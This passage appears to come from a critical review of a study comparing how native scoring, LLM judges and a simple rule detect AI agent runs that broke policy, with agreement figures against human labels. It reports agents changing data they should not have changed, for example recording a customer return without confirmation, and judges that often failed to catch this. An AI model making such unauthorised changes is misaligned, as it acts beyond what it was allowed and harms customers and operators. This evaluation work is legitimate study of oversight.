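To find out what each scorer did measure, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any scorer's verdict. They answered separate questions about whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. With weights to make the sample represent all the runs, agreement with these labels was:

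| | Task | Policy | Decision to change data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Im concludes that the scorers are separate instruments that measure different properties. The table supports this for native scoring, which tracks the task and the data decision fairly well but not policy compliance. The support is weaker for the judge, which didn't do clearly better than a rule that always answers "yes" on any of the three questions. The judge's consistency shows that it responds to something stable in the transcripts, but the study doesn't establish what that is.

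A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed the results only partly. Without the policy document, it agreed with people on 73.7% of task labels but still passed six of the 11 runs in which the agent had made a change it should not have made. Giving it the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad. It failed all 11 of those runs, but also 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect.

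Im also tested a simple rule that compares whether a task calls for a data change with whether one occurred. The rule caught all 11 runs, but it was almost certain to, because these were the runs with an unexpected change that people also judged wrong. In a fairer test, on all 53 runs in which people judged the data decision wrong, the simple rule caught 24, native scoring caught 40 and the original judge caught 8.

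The meaning of the human policy labels changed during the study. The two annotators at first agreed on only 65.0% of runs, so they met and settled on a narrower criterion, under which an agent complied if the final state complied, even if the agent had made missteps and corrected them. Agreement rose to 74.2%, although κ was still only 0.31. The new criterion suits a company that cares about the final state of its database, but it would not suit the invented team, which counts a run as unsafe if the agent records a return without the customer's confirmation, even if the agent immediately reverses it.
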